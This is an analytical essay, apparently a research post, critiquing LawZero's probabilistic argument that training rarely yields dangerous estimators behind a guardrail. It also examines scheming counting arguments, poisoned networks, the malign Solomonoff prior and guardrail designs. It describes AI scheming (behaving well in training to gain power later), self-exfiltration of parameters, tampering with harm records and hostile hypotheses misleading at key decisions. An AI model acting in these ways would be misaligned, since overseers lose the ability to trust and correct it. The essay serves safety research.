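LawZero argues that training is unlikely to produce a harmful estimator by accident, starting from the premise that such estimators are rare. Bengio illustrated this in a talk with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, a player who moves at random has a 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, chance of winning. An estimator would need a similar series of well-chosen answers to steer people towards a harm that is difficult to bring about, so Bengio expects such estimators to make up only a tiny fraction of possible estimators.

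Go programs that play well are rare among all possible programs, but training finds them because it rewards winning. So the rarity of dangerous estimators helps only if nothing guides training towards them. Bengio and colleagues use one number for how rare these estimators are and another for how much training accidentally favours them, and prove that the chance of getting a dangerous estimator is at most the product of the two.

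### What makes an estimator dangerous

The designers first name a harmful event, H, such as the system copying its parameters to a server that its operators don't control. The argument concerns harms that a single mistake would be unlikely to cause. The guardrail measures how much releasing an answer q would raise the risk of H as a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | stay silent).

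A negative Δ counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers choose. In LawZero's toxin example, the estimated chance of harm was 30% if the answer was released. If the chance were 1% with the answer withheld, Δ would be about 3.7.

This check relies on the estimator's own estimates. If an estimator gave H the same probability in both cases, Δ would be zero and the system would release the answer, however harmful it was.

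Whether the estimator is dangerous depends on the whole period of use. Write γ for the policy of answering questions with estimator Q behind the guardrail. The remaining risk is

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | follow γ) − logit Pₙ(H | always stay silent),

again with negative values counted as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is above A_safe, a limit that people set. These probabilities come from the posterior, Pₙ, so an estimator can't pass by underestimating its own risk. But an estimator can count as safe merely because the data were too poor for the posterior to reflect a hazard. The definition also treats silence as the cautious choice, which would be wrong for a system meant to warn people about gas leaks.

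The definition counts an estimator as dangerous if its errors let H happen, whether those errors come from a hidden goal, a misreading of the word "harm" or ignorance. The argument therefore covers more than goal drift, but it also requires showing that all these failures are rare.

### The bound

Divide the possible losses into narrow intervals of equal width. All the estimators whose loss falls in the same interval form a loss band. When engineers set a network's parameters at random, some fraction of the networks in each band will be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the most that training multiplies the dangerous fraction, in any band and at any step. The safety theorem (Theorem 5.26 in the paper) is that, at every step of training,

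P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove it, split the probability by loss band:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) P(band).

P(dangerous | band) is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, by the definitions of C_bad and R_shell. The band probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

For example, suppose 60% of training runs end in a band where one random network in a million is dangerous, and 40% end in a band where three in a million are. If training multiplies the dangerous fraction in each band by at most 10, the overall chance of getting a dangerous network is at most 18 in a million. The theorem gives a looser limit of 30 in a million.

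The same algebra would work for any property of an estimator, such as underestimating rainfall. The theorem is informative only if both factors are small. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of danger is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. The proof doesn't use consequence invariance, but that property is the main reason Bengio and colleagues give for expecting C_bad to be small. Without a signal about outcomes, training could concentrate on dangerous estimators only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the size of the gradients.

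For readers who doubt this, the paper offers a weaker result that doesn't need either factor. As training brings the estimator closer to the posterior, its risk approaches a(Pₙ), which is acceptable as long as a(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe. That condition can fail because small risks can add up. If 100 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added, a 0.1% chance of harm would become 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. But the weaker result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous estimator before then.

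### The geometry of errors

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that dangerous estimators are rare within a band. It treats each estimator as a point in a space with one dimension per question, where each coordinate is the difference between the estimator's answer and the posterior's. In the simplest case, estimators with equal loss lie on a sphere centered on the posterior. Of the d dimensions, m are relevant to the harm, and v is the share of the total squared error that lies in those m dimensions. If every point on the sphere is equally likely, v is m/d on average, or 1% with 10,000 dimensions and 100 relevant ones. Values of v far from this average are rare for much the same reason that 10,000 coin tosses almost never give 60% heads.

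Bengio and colleagues put the chance of a share of at least v below

exp[−(d/2) D(v ‖ m/d)],

where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). For a share of 5%, this comes to less than 10⁻⁸⁹.

Their formula has the two arguments of D in the wrong order. For example, with 2 relevant dimensions out of 100, the exact chance of a share of at least 30% is 0.7⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the formula puts it below 3 × 10⁻¹³. The correct bound uses D(m/d ‖ v). For the original example, it gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴, which is still tiny, so the mistake doesn't undermine the general idea.

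More importantly, the rarity seems to come from how many critical errors the harm requires and how large they must be. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the astronomical number of possible questions, but unrelated questions seem to add almost no protection. A dangerous estimator presumably needs errors of a certain size on the 100 critical questions, however many unrelated questions exist. In the original example, those questions had 5% of the total squared error, so their average squared error was five times the overall average. With a million questions, five times the average is a share of only 0.05%, and the probability of that is at most about 10⁻⁵². A 5% share would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but it would require far larger errors on the critical questions than in the original example.

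The full version of the argument adds three corrections. Within a band, the chance of danger is at most

exp[K_train + K_init + ln N − dΨ],

where dΨ measures the rarity that comes from the geometry and is about 124 in the corrected example. N is the number of different error patterns that would allow the harm. K_init allows for random initialisation producing dangerous networks more often than an even spread over the band would, and K_train allows for accidental favouritism in training. Bengio and colleagues expect ln N and K_train to be on the order of m, far below d. But the geometric term is also on the order of m if the critical errors only have to be several times the average. If ln N and K_train were both exactly 100, they would raise the limit by a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, and it would no longer rule anything out. The result depends on constants that nobody has measured.

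The paper acknowledges that an even spread over a sphere is a special case. Some errors barely affect the loss, so estimators in the same band can differ widely in those errors. If harmful errors are of this kind, dangerous estimators can stop being rare.

### One cause for thousands of errors

Bengio and colleagues imagine an estimator that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm they consider is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were well at the start. They suppose this would take 100 harmful replies to each user, so the estimator would have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of the estimators in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

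The 1% is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Even so, the figure is misleading, because a network's errors often have a common cause. If an estimator never learned that a chatbot's replies can affect a user's mental health, it would give the same probability of harm whether or not the system sent a reply. That one gap in its knowledge would make Δ zero for all 10,000 replies and disable the guardrail for all of them.

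A better estimate would start from the cause of the errors. If a mechanism that produced all 10,000 errors took 1,000 bits to specify, a random network would contain it with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. That is still negligible, but it is nearly 10¹⁹⁷⁰⁰ times the probability calculated by treating the errors as independent. The probability would be about one in a billion for a 30-bit mechanism and one in a thousand for a 10-bit mechanism.

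The relevant measure is how many bits the mechanism adds to an estimator that already predicts well. Such an estimator has to represent people, harm and the effects of what people read, and a mechanism that lowered its harm estimates could reuse those representations. Demski similarly argued that a learned optimiser may add little to a predictor that already models people who plan. An estimator that doesn't know about an effect might even need fewer bits than one that does, because a network has to learn that an effect exists before it can account for it.

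One of the paper's replies to objections of this kind is that errors which consistently favour a harm will usually conflict with other things the estimator has to explain. For example, an estimator that ignored the effects of chatbots would do badly at explaining the medical records of people whom chatbots had harmed. This is a good reason to doubt that an estimator would miss a well-documented effect. It is a weaker reason when the harm is new, because there are few records for the error to conflict with.

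Bengio and colleagues also require training to give a minimum weight to the questions that the guardrail relies on, so that errors on them raise the loss. But the penalty could be very small. Suppose safety questions get 1% of the training weight, and a mechanism distorts one in a thousand of them by 20 percentage points. The average squared error rises by

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2² = 0.0000004.

Two estimators that differ this little could easily be in the same loss band. Engineers could increase the penalty by putting more weight on the questions most relevant to H, but only for harms they had thought of.

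Finally, the paper replies that a systematic misunderstanding would still have to be rare within its band and would still get no help from training. That may be true, but it repeats the claim that the two factors are small without giving a new reason to believe it.

### Networks that nobody can sample

R_shell is a fraction of randomly initialised networks, almost all of which output nonsense. A random network has essentially no chance of predicting the weather or achieving a complicated harmful goal. The fraction that matters is the one within the bands that training reaches, and random initialisation almost never produces a network in those bands.

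Suppose a random network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of having a loss low enough to be useful, and a 10⁻¹⁰⁰³ chance of being both useful and dangerous. Networks that are both would be extremely rare overall but would make up one in a thousand of the useful ones. Bengio's comparison with Go concerns rarity among all predictors, so it doesn't settle how rare dangerous networks are among the useful ones. The formal paper acknowledges that its argument needs dangerous estimators to be rare at each level of loss. It argues that large errors across many questions would move an estimator into a higher loss band, and that smaller sets of errors would contribute to the harm only if they fell on the right questions and in the right direction. This is plausible for scattered errors but, again, less plausible for errors with a common cause.

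Nobody can measure the fraction directly, because engineers could generate random networks for the lifetime of the universe without getting one that predicts well. They can train good estimators, but then they observe the combined effect of R_shell and C_bad. The definition also takes the worst fraction in any band, including bands that training is very unlikely to visit, which makes the bound more cautious but even harder to estimate.

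### Counting arguments for and against scheming

Researchers also use claims about proportions to argue that training is likely to produce dangerous systems. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes such an argument about schemers, which are systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training is a good strategy for most such goals. So more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high rewards, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of this counting argument.

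Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems out of a possible 100 million. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems gets most of the others wrong, so by this reasoning the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data, so the number of possible schemers doesn't show how likely one is. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

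Their example also counts against the chatbot calculation. A four-digit sum has 19,999 possible answers, so a network that guessed each one independently would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰ of getting 1,000 new sums right. But a network that has learned to add can get them right, even though training never scored any of them, because one mechanism produces all the answers. One mechanism could likewise make an estimator get thousands of guardrail questions wrong.

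In the discussion below the essay, defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count parameter settings. A simple function leaves many parameters free to take any value, so far more settings produce it than produce a complicated one. Addition is simple, so this count correctly predicts that networks will learn it. Counting then still works as a method, but the conclusion depends on which systems are simple. A schemer's goal might be very simple, as Carlsmith notes, but a schemer also needs machinery for planning and concealment.

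*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the underlying difficulty. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to make the choice.

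LawZero's theorem partly avoids this problem, because R_shell refers to a specific procedure for setting parameters at random. The geometric argument reintroduces the problem by measuring the space of answers, as the count of addition functions did. K_init is supposed to convert one measure into the other. In the chatbot example, K_init would have to be about 45,000 to cover the difference between 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and 10⁻³⁰¹.

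Carlsmith and LawZero can reach opposite conclusions partly because they count different groups. Carlsmith asks which goal a capable system has, given that it pursues one and understands its training. LawZero considers all estimators with a given loss, whether or not they have goals. Most estimators could be harmless even if most of those with long-term goals were schemers. This favours LawZero to some extent, since an estimator can predict well without any goal about the world, and Carlsmith's argument assumes the system already has one. But the theorem covers one harmful event at a time. Many goals could lead an estimator to help the system escape human control, and all of those estimators count towards R_shell for that event.

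### Which networks gradient descent favours

C_bad compares training with random choice among networks in the same loss band. According to the volume hypothesis, the two give similar results, because networks that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than other networks with low loss, and gradient descent finds them simply because there are more of them. If the hypothesis also held for dangerous networks, C_bad would be close to 1. Alternatively, gradient descent may have biases of its own, which could make it more or less likely than random choice to find dangerous networks.

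Experiments on the volume hypothesis had seemed to conflict. When researchers drew random parameters until a network fitted its training data perfectly, the resulting networks generalised poorly, but estimates of volume supported the hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these experiments had used datasets of different sizes. For several network designs and datasets, they estimated how many binary networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training data grew.

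This is mildly encouraging for LawZero, which plans to use very large datasets. But test accuracy is an average over many questions, and C_bad concerns a rare property that might hardly affect that average. Two ways of choosing networks could give the same average accuracy while one produced dangerous networks a million times as often as the other.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a way to estimate a trained network's local volume, which is the probability that randomly chosen parameters would give a network that behaves in nearly the same way. "Poisoned" networks, which generalise badly, had smaller volumes than ordinary ones. An estimator that is accurate in training and harmful in use would be a kind of poisoned network, so this is some evidence that such estimators are rarer than honest ones. The paper says its results are broadly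 consistent with the volume hypothesis, but that more research is needed to confirm any specific version of it.

Networks that do badly on new data can be close to ones that do well. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing would score 50%. They were usually near the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Ordinary gradient descent avoided the poisoned networks without any added safeguard. That is encouraging for LawZero, but in this task the pattern in the training data also gave the right answers to new questions.

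A bias towards simplicity may help more against some dangerous estimators than others. Belrose and Pope note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. This tendency makes a schemer less likely, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer in training. It offers no such protection against an estimator that underestimates one type of harm in tests as well as in use. Testers could catch that estimator more easily than a schemer, but only if they knew the correct answers.

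### Searching for counterexamples

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to refute the claim that dangerous estimators are rare. Engineers would train many estimators from different random starting points, note which loss bands they end up in, and search those bands for dangerous estimators. If they found many, R_shell could not be as small as LawZero hopes, but finding none would not prove that it is small. Bengio and colleagues suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics and one that adds noise to gradient descent so that it moves among networks with similar losses.

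The search would have to measure how common dangerous estimators are. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made bad networks that are near good ones, which shows that such networks exist but not how often training would produce one by accident.

The most direct test is to train many estimators in the ordinary way and check whether each is dangerous. This measures the overall chance that training produces a dangerous one, without separating the two factors. If 1,000 independent runs produced no dangerous estimator, the chance would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound would be useful, but it is far above 10⁻⁵⁴, and training a large model 1,000 times would be extremely expensive.

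The appendix also describes a test of C_bad. Researchers could take estimators with similar losses and check whether the quantities that guide training, such as the gradients and the curvature of the loss, predict which ones are dangerous. If they do so reliably, training could favour dangerous estimators by accident. Truly dangerous estimators might be too rare to study this way, so the researchers would use a milder failure as a stand-in. The paper suggests that adding noise to training might reduce this accidental bias, but notes that nobody has worked out the noise's effect.

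All of these tests require researchers to recognise a dangerous estimator, but the definition depends on a posterior that nobody can compute for the real world. For now, researchers could use a simulated world small enough that they can compute it. They could choose a harm that requires 20 underestimates, give all 20 a possible common cause, and train 1,000 estimators. If each underestimate appeared in 10% of runs and the errors were independent, the probability of all 20 appearing together in a given run would be 10⁻²⁰. Even one estimator with all 20 would therefore show that the errors were not independent, and several would give a first measurement of how much a common cause raises the risk.

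## Hostile agents among the estimator's hypotheses

If Paul Christiano is right that some explanations of an estimator's data involve agents who want to influence its users, even an estimator that matched the Bayesian posterior perfectly might mislead people. Its estimates would then serve the goal of an agent in one of its hypotheses rather than a goal of its own.

Christiano's argument concerns an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so shorter programs get more weight. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, and LawZero's prior favours short theories in the same way. The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a few lines of code that simulate a universe for billions of years count as simple.

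### How a hostile hypothesis could win trust

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realise that predictors there may use the Solomonoff prior.
3. They simulate such a predictor's world and copy its data to a place in their own universe that a short program would read out. That program is then one of the predictor's hypotheses.
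4. The hypothesis predicts correctly until an important decision, when the beings change the output to suit their aims.
5. The hypothesis is simple enough to have substantial weight.

The last step matters most. When two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the data never change the ratio of their weights, so that ratio depends only on their lengths. A hostile hypothesis would have about 0.1% of the combined weight if it were ten bits longer than the honest one, and about 99.9% if it were ten bits shorter.

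A hostile hypothesis could be shorter than the honest one because it doesn't have to spell out where the data come from. The honest hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and the source of the data, such as a certain camera on a certain planet. The hostile program can leave out the source because the beings choose to simulate predictors that matter. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on predictors whose version of the prior favours them, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions. Together, these gains are equivalent to 30 to 40 bits. To estimate how long the description of a suitable universe would be, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and arrives at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The honest hypothesis also has to describe a universe, so either one could be shorter.

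### Objections to the premises

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) says the hostile universe would need to be simple, produce intelligent life without special instructions, and have enough computing power for many simulations. Life would also need to appear fairly early, because a program that reads out data at a very late time may need many bits to specify that time. Xu answers a similar point by noting that some huge numbers have short descriptions.

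The second premise requires beings who care a great deal about universes they will never see. If many groups of these beings had different aims, their influence might cancel out. Xu answers that the simplest universe could have most of the weight, or that 100 rival groups could agree to each interfere 1% of the time.

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objects to the third premise. The objection is that the beings live in a computable universe and no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so they can't work out what a predictor using it would conclude. A reply to the post points out that understanding an algorithm well enough to influence it often takes much less computing power than running it.

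The switch away from honest prediction follows from the beings' own plans, so nobody has to write it into the program. This answers the natural objection to the fourth premise that a program which switches must be longer than one that never does. Wyeth's better objection is that only a few moments have short descriptions, so simple points at which to interfere become rarer over time. Each one that passes without interference counts against the hostile hypothesis, and the predictor should eventually learn to disregard it. But this might take many years, and a single well-timed error could be enough.

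Cohen and Hutter's reply concerns the fifth premise. They argue that a simpler explanation would produce the same data without the beings. Wyeth used to reject the argument for a similar reason, since the beings' program also has to locate the predictor's planet. Wyeth now thinks that the program may need little extra code for most of this information, because the beings would simulate only places where someone makes decisions. The Solomonoff prior, by contrast, doesn't favor data from a predictor over data from the inside of a star. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. That seems fair, and it suggests a partial remedy, building the fact that someone is using a predictor into the prior.

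Known limits on a predictor's total error don't rule out harm from hostile hypotheses. In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one commenter notes that such a predictor's total error exceeds that of any K-bit program among its hypotheses by at most K bits. Another replies that a hostile hypothesis can stay within this limit and choose when to be wrong. If K is 1,000, the limit allows about 150 errors as bad as giving a 1% probability to something that then happens.

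### From ideal predictors to networks

No real estimator could simulate universes, so the argument doesn't literally apply to real estimators. But David Matolcsi (2024) argues that it doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. A review posted below Xu's essay gives three conditions that would suffice: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to estimate what simulators would want. A network could meet the third by reasoning about simulators in general terms, though there is no evidence that any network has done so.

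*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that even a small weight on such hypotheses could matter for questions with unlikely premises. Suppose an estimator gives a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation whose operators will cause a certain strange event, and that the event has a one-in-a-billion chance in the ordinary world. If someone asks what would follow the event, the simulation hypothesis gets 99.9% of the weight, so the answer depends almost entirely on what the simulators want.

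### Predicting a manipulator

Agents in the real world can also influence an honest estimator's users. In a comment on Demski's *Prospectus*, Wentworth imagines Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate people through their predictive models. Suppose people ask a model what Dr Nefarious will do. If the answer depends on Dr Nefarious's real plans, Dr Nefarious has some control over the answer and, through it, over them. If it doesn't, the answer is useless as a prediction. Wentworth concludes that the only way to avoid the problem is not to ask, and thinks the underlying difficulty is that nobody has worked out what they want the model to do in such a case.

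Suppose Dr Nefarious will poison a reservoir unless the city pays a ransom. The estimator accurately puts the chance of poisoning without payment at 95%, and the city pays. Dr Nefarious has manipulated the city, but the estimator's answer was unbiased. In Christiano's argument, the manipulator may not exist, and the estimator would give a wrong answer to an ordinary question, such as whether a valve is safe, because it gave too much weight to a hypothesis about the manipulator. The city can deal with Dr Nefarious by adopting a policy on threats, but engineers would have to change how the estimator weighs or combines its hypotheses to deal with Christiano's problem.

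### Acting only where hypotheses agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a way of combining hypotheses that gives a hostile one little influence. The system imitates a human and maintains many hypotheses about how the human chooses actions. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.05, it keeps the first three. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the human.

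For example, suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives each 0.5. The system takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.4, and asks the human with probability 0.1.

Suppose a hostile hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the human opening a valve, while the true hypothesis assigns one in a million. The system opens the valve on its own at most one time in a million and almost always asks the human instead. The human's choice then counts against the hostile hypothesis. As long as the system keeps the true hypothesis, a hostile one can cause extra questions but can't make the system do something the human would almost never do.

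Let w be the true hypothesis's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that the system keeps this hypothesis forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also limit how often the system asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because this is finite, questions become rarer over time. The final theorem shows that events that would be extremely unlikely if the human always acted remain unlikely when the imitator acts, as long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis.

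The bounds in these theorems are very weak. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the system keeps the true hypothesis with at least 99% probability, but the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Over 1,000 steps, the final theorem is informative only about events that the human would cause with a probability below roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The system did far better in a toy simulation, where it chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients and had about half a million hypotheses. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked for help about 490 times in some 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit.

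The theorems assume that the truth is among the hypotheses and that engineers can set α well below the truth's prior weight. The last theorem also assumes that an action has the same effects no matter who chose it. Cohen and colleagues say that the first assumption is unrealistic in many settings and that they have no general method for choosing α.

Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post that announced the paper, argue that many hostile hypotheses could each mislead at a different moment, so each question might eliminate only one of them. One commenter sketches a variant that needs about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the total prior weight of hostile hypotheses and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the true one. A ratio ε/δ of 1,000 would be manageable, but another commenter thinks the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean at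 least about 10³⁰ questions.

The other problem is that training a neural network finds one set of parameters, which is more like picking a single hypothesis than weighing an explicit, ranked list of them. Engineers could train several networks from different random starting points and ask a human whenever the networks disagreed. This would catch an error that only one network made, but not one that they all made. An estimator also faces questions that no human can answer, such as whether a bank will fail next year.

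### Relying on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

A guardrail can use a similar idea without asking anyone. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of the hypotheses is correct, though it isn't known which. The average of the hypotheses' harm estimates could be lower than the correct estimate, but the highest can't be. Using the highest estimate from all hypotheses, however implausible, would forbid almost everything, so the guardrail considers only those with enough posterior weight.

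The selection rule is the same as in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's system. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, where δ is now the accepted chance of failure, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true hypothesis) ≤ max P(harm | kept hypothesis)

at every step. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule works once there are enough of them. The guardrail can then use the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm.

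Suppose a hostile hypothesis has 99% of the weight and puts the chance of a gas leak at 0.1%, while the true hypothesis has 1% of the weight and puts it at 90%. The weighted average is about 1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. A guardrail that used the highest estimate would block it. But a hostile hypothesis could also exaggerate dangers to block useful actions, and using the highest estimate would not protect against that.

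Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simple game with ten slot machines, in which an unusually high payout counts as an explosion and ends the game. The guardrail rejected nearly every action when α was small and allowed frequent explosions when α was large. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The game had 1,024 equally likely payout rules, so a 95% guarantee required an α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore probably applies only where the guardrail is too cautious to be useful.

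The method is more promising when records of harm might be unreliable. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "someone recorded that harm occurred" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the guardrail would keep both hypotheses until the first act of tampering. If the true hypothesis counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail could block that act.

The 2024 paper leaves open how to find the most cautious plausible hypothesis quickly and how to allow for a network's errors. LawZero's later guardrail uses the estimator's approximation of the posterior average, with safety margins, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

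### LawZero's answer

In their formal paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent, since conditioning on data ignores the effects of releasing an answer. They add that if a malicious explanation dominated the posterior, people could discover this by asking the estimator how it explains the data. The posterior would also assign a high probability to the harms that agent would cause, making the guardrail more likely to withhold answers. A malicious process hidden in the network's parameters would be a departure from the posterior, and they rely on the rarity argument to address that risk.

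This works well for agents in the real world. If the records suggest that a company has been hiding leaks, a posterior that gives weight to that possibility will predict more leaks. It fails for the agents in Christiano's argument, because the harm they plan lies outside the world their hypothesis describes. In the gas leak example, the hostile hypothesis implies that the plant is safe, and the leak happens in the real world because people relied on that false hypothesis. So the predicted risk is low when the hostile hypothesis has most of the weight.

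A better safeguard is to ask the estimator directly how probable it is that its data come from a simulation whose operators intend to interfere. If simulation hypotheses had 99% of the weight, an accurate estimator would give a high probability. Engineers should repeat the question with the same premises as each important safety query, since an unlikely premise can raise the weight of a simulation hypothesis from tiny to nearly 100%. The check works only if the network has learned to represent such hypotheses in words.

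Bengio and colleagues also expect that only a small part of a broad prior will go to mechanisms that could sustain a difficult harmful plan. But as with dangerous estimators, the risk depends on these mechanisms' share of the hypotheses that fit the data. Christiano argues that a few mechanisms with short descriptions could make that share large.

### A neutral prior and honest data

LawZero's answer requires an "epistemically neutral" prior, such as one that favors short descriptions. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of language (more exactly, of the universal machine that runs the descriptions as programs) a big open question in the field. Switching from one language to another changes lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 30 bits changes relative weights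 by a factor of about a billion.

A common reply is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this is in tension with another reply, that computers can approximate the prior. Convergence also helps little here, because a hostile hypothesis makes the same predictions as the honest one until the decision that matters. Xu discusses choosing the prior's language at random, based on precise historical data, so that outsiders can't predict which hypotheses will get more weight.

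Neural networks may be biased towards a kind of simplicity other than short program length. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) distinguishes description length from the learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters a model effectively uses. A hostile hypothesis might be simple by one measure and complicated by the other, so we can't infer from the debate about short programs what gradient descent would favour.

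Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to select data that steer the estimator's users, especially once the data are contextualised, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They don't analyse deliberate attacks. Wentworth describes an exotic attack in which someone publishes a string of bits that a hostile hypothesis predicts. If the other hypotheses treat the string as random, 40 bits would multiply the hostile hypothesis's weight relative to theirs by about a trillion. The publisher and the simulated beings would have to choose the same string without any contact, by predicting each other's choices.

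Ordinary selection is much easier. Suppose a valve fails 20% of the time, and its manufacturer tests it 50 times but publishes only the 40 passes. Every published record is true, so contextualisation has nothing to correct. An estimator that started with all failure rates equally likely and assumed the records were complete would put the chance of failure at about 2%. LawZero's framework represents which records enter the dataset, so the estimator could consider the hypothesis that the manufacturer withheld failures, but it would need evidence from other sources, such as accident reports or independent tests, to give that hypothesis enough weight. Manufacturers would have more reason to withhold failures once regulators relied on the estimator.
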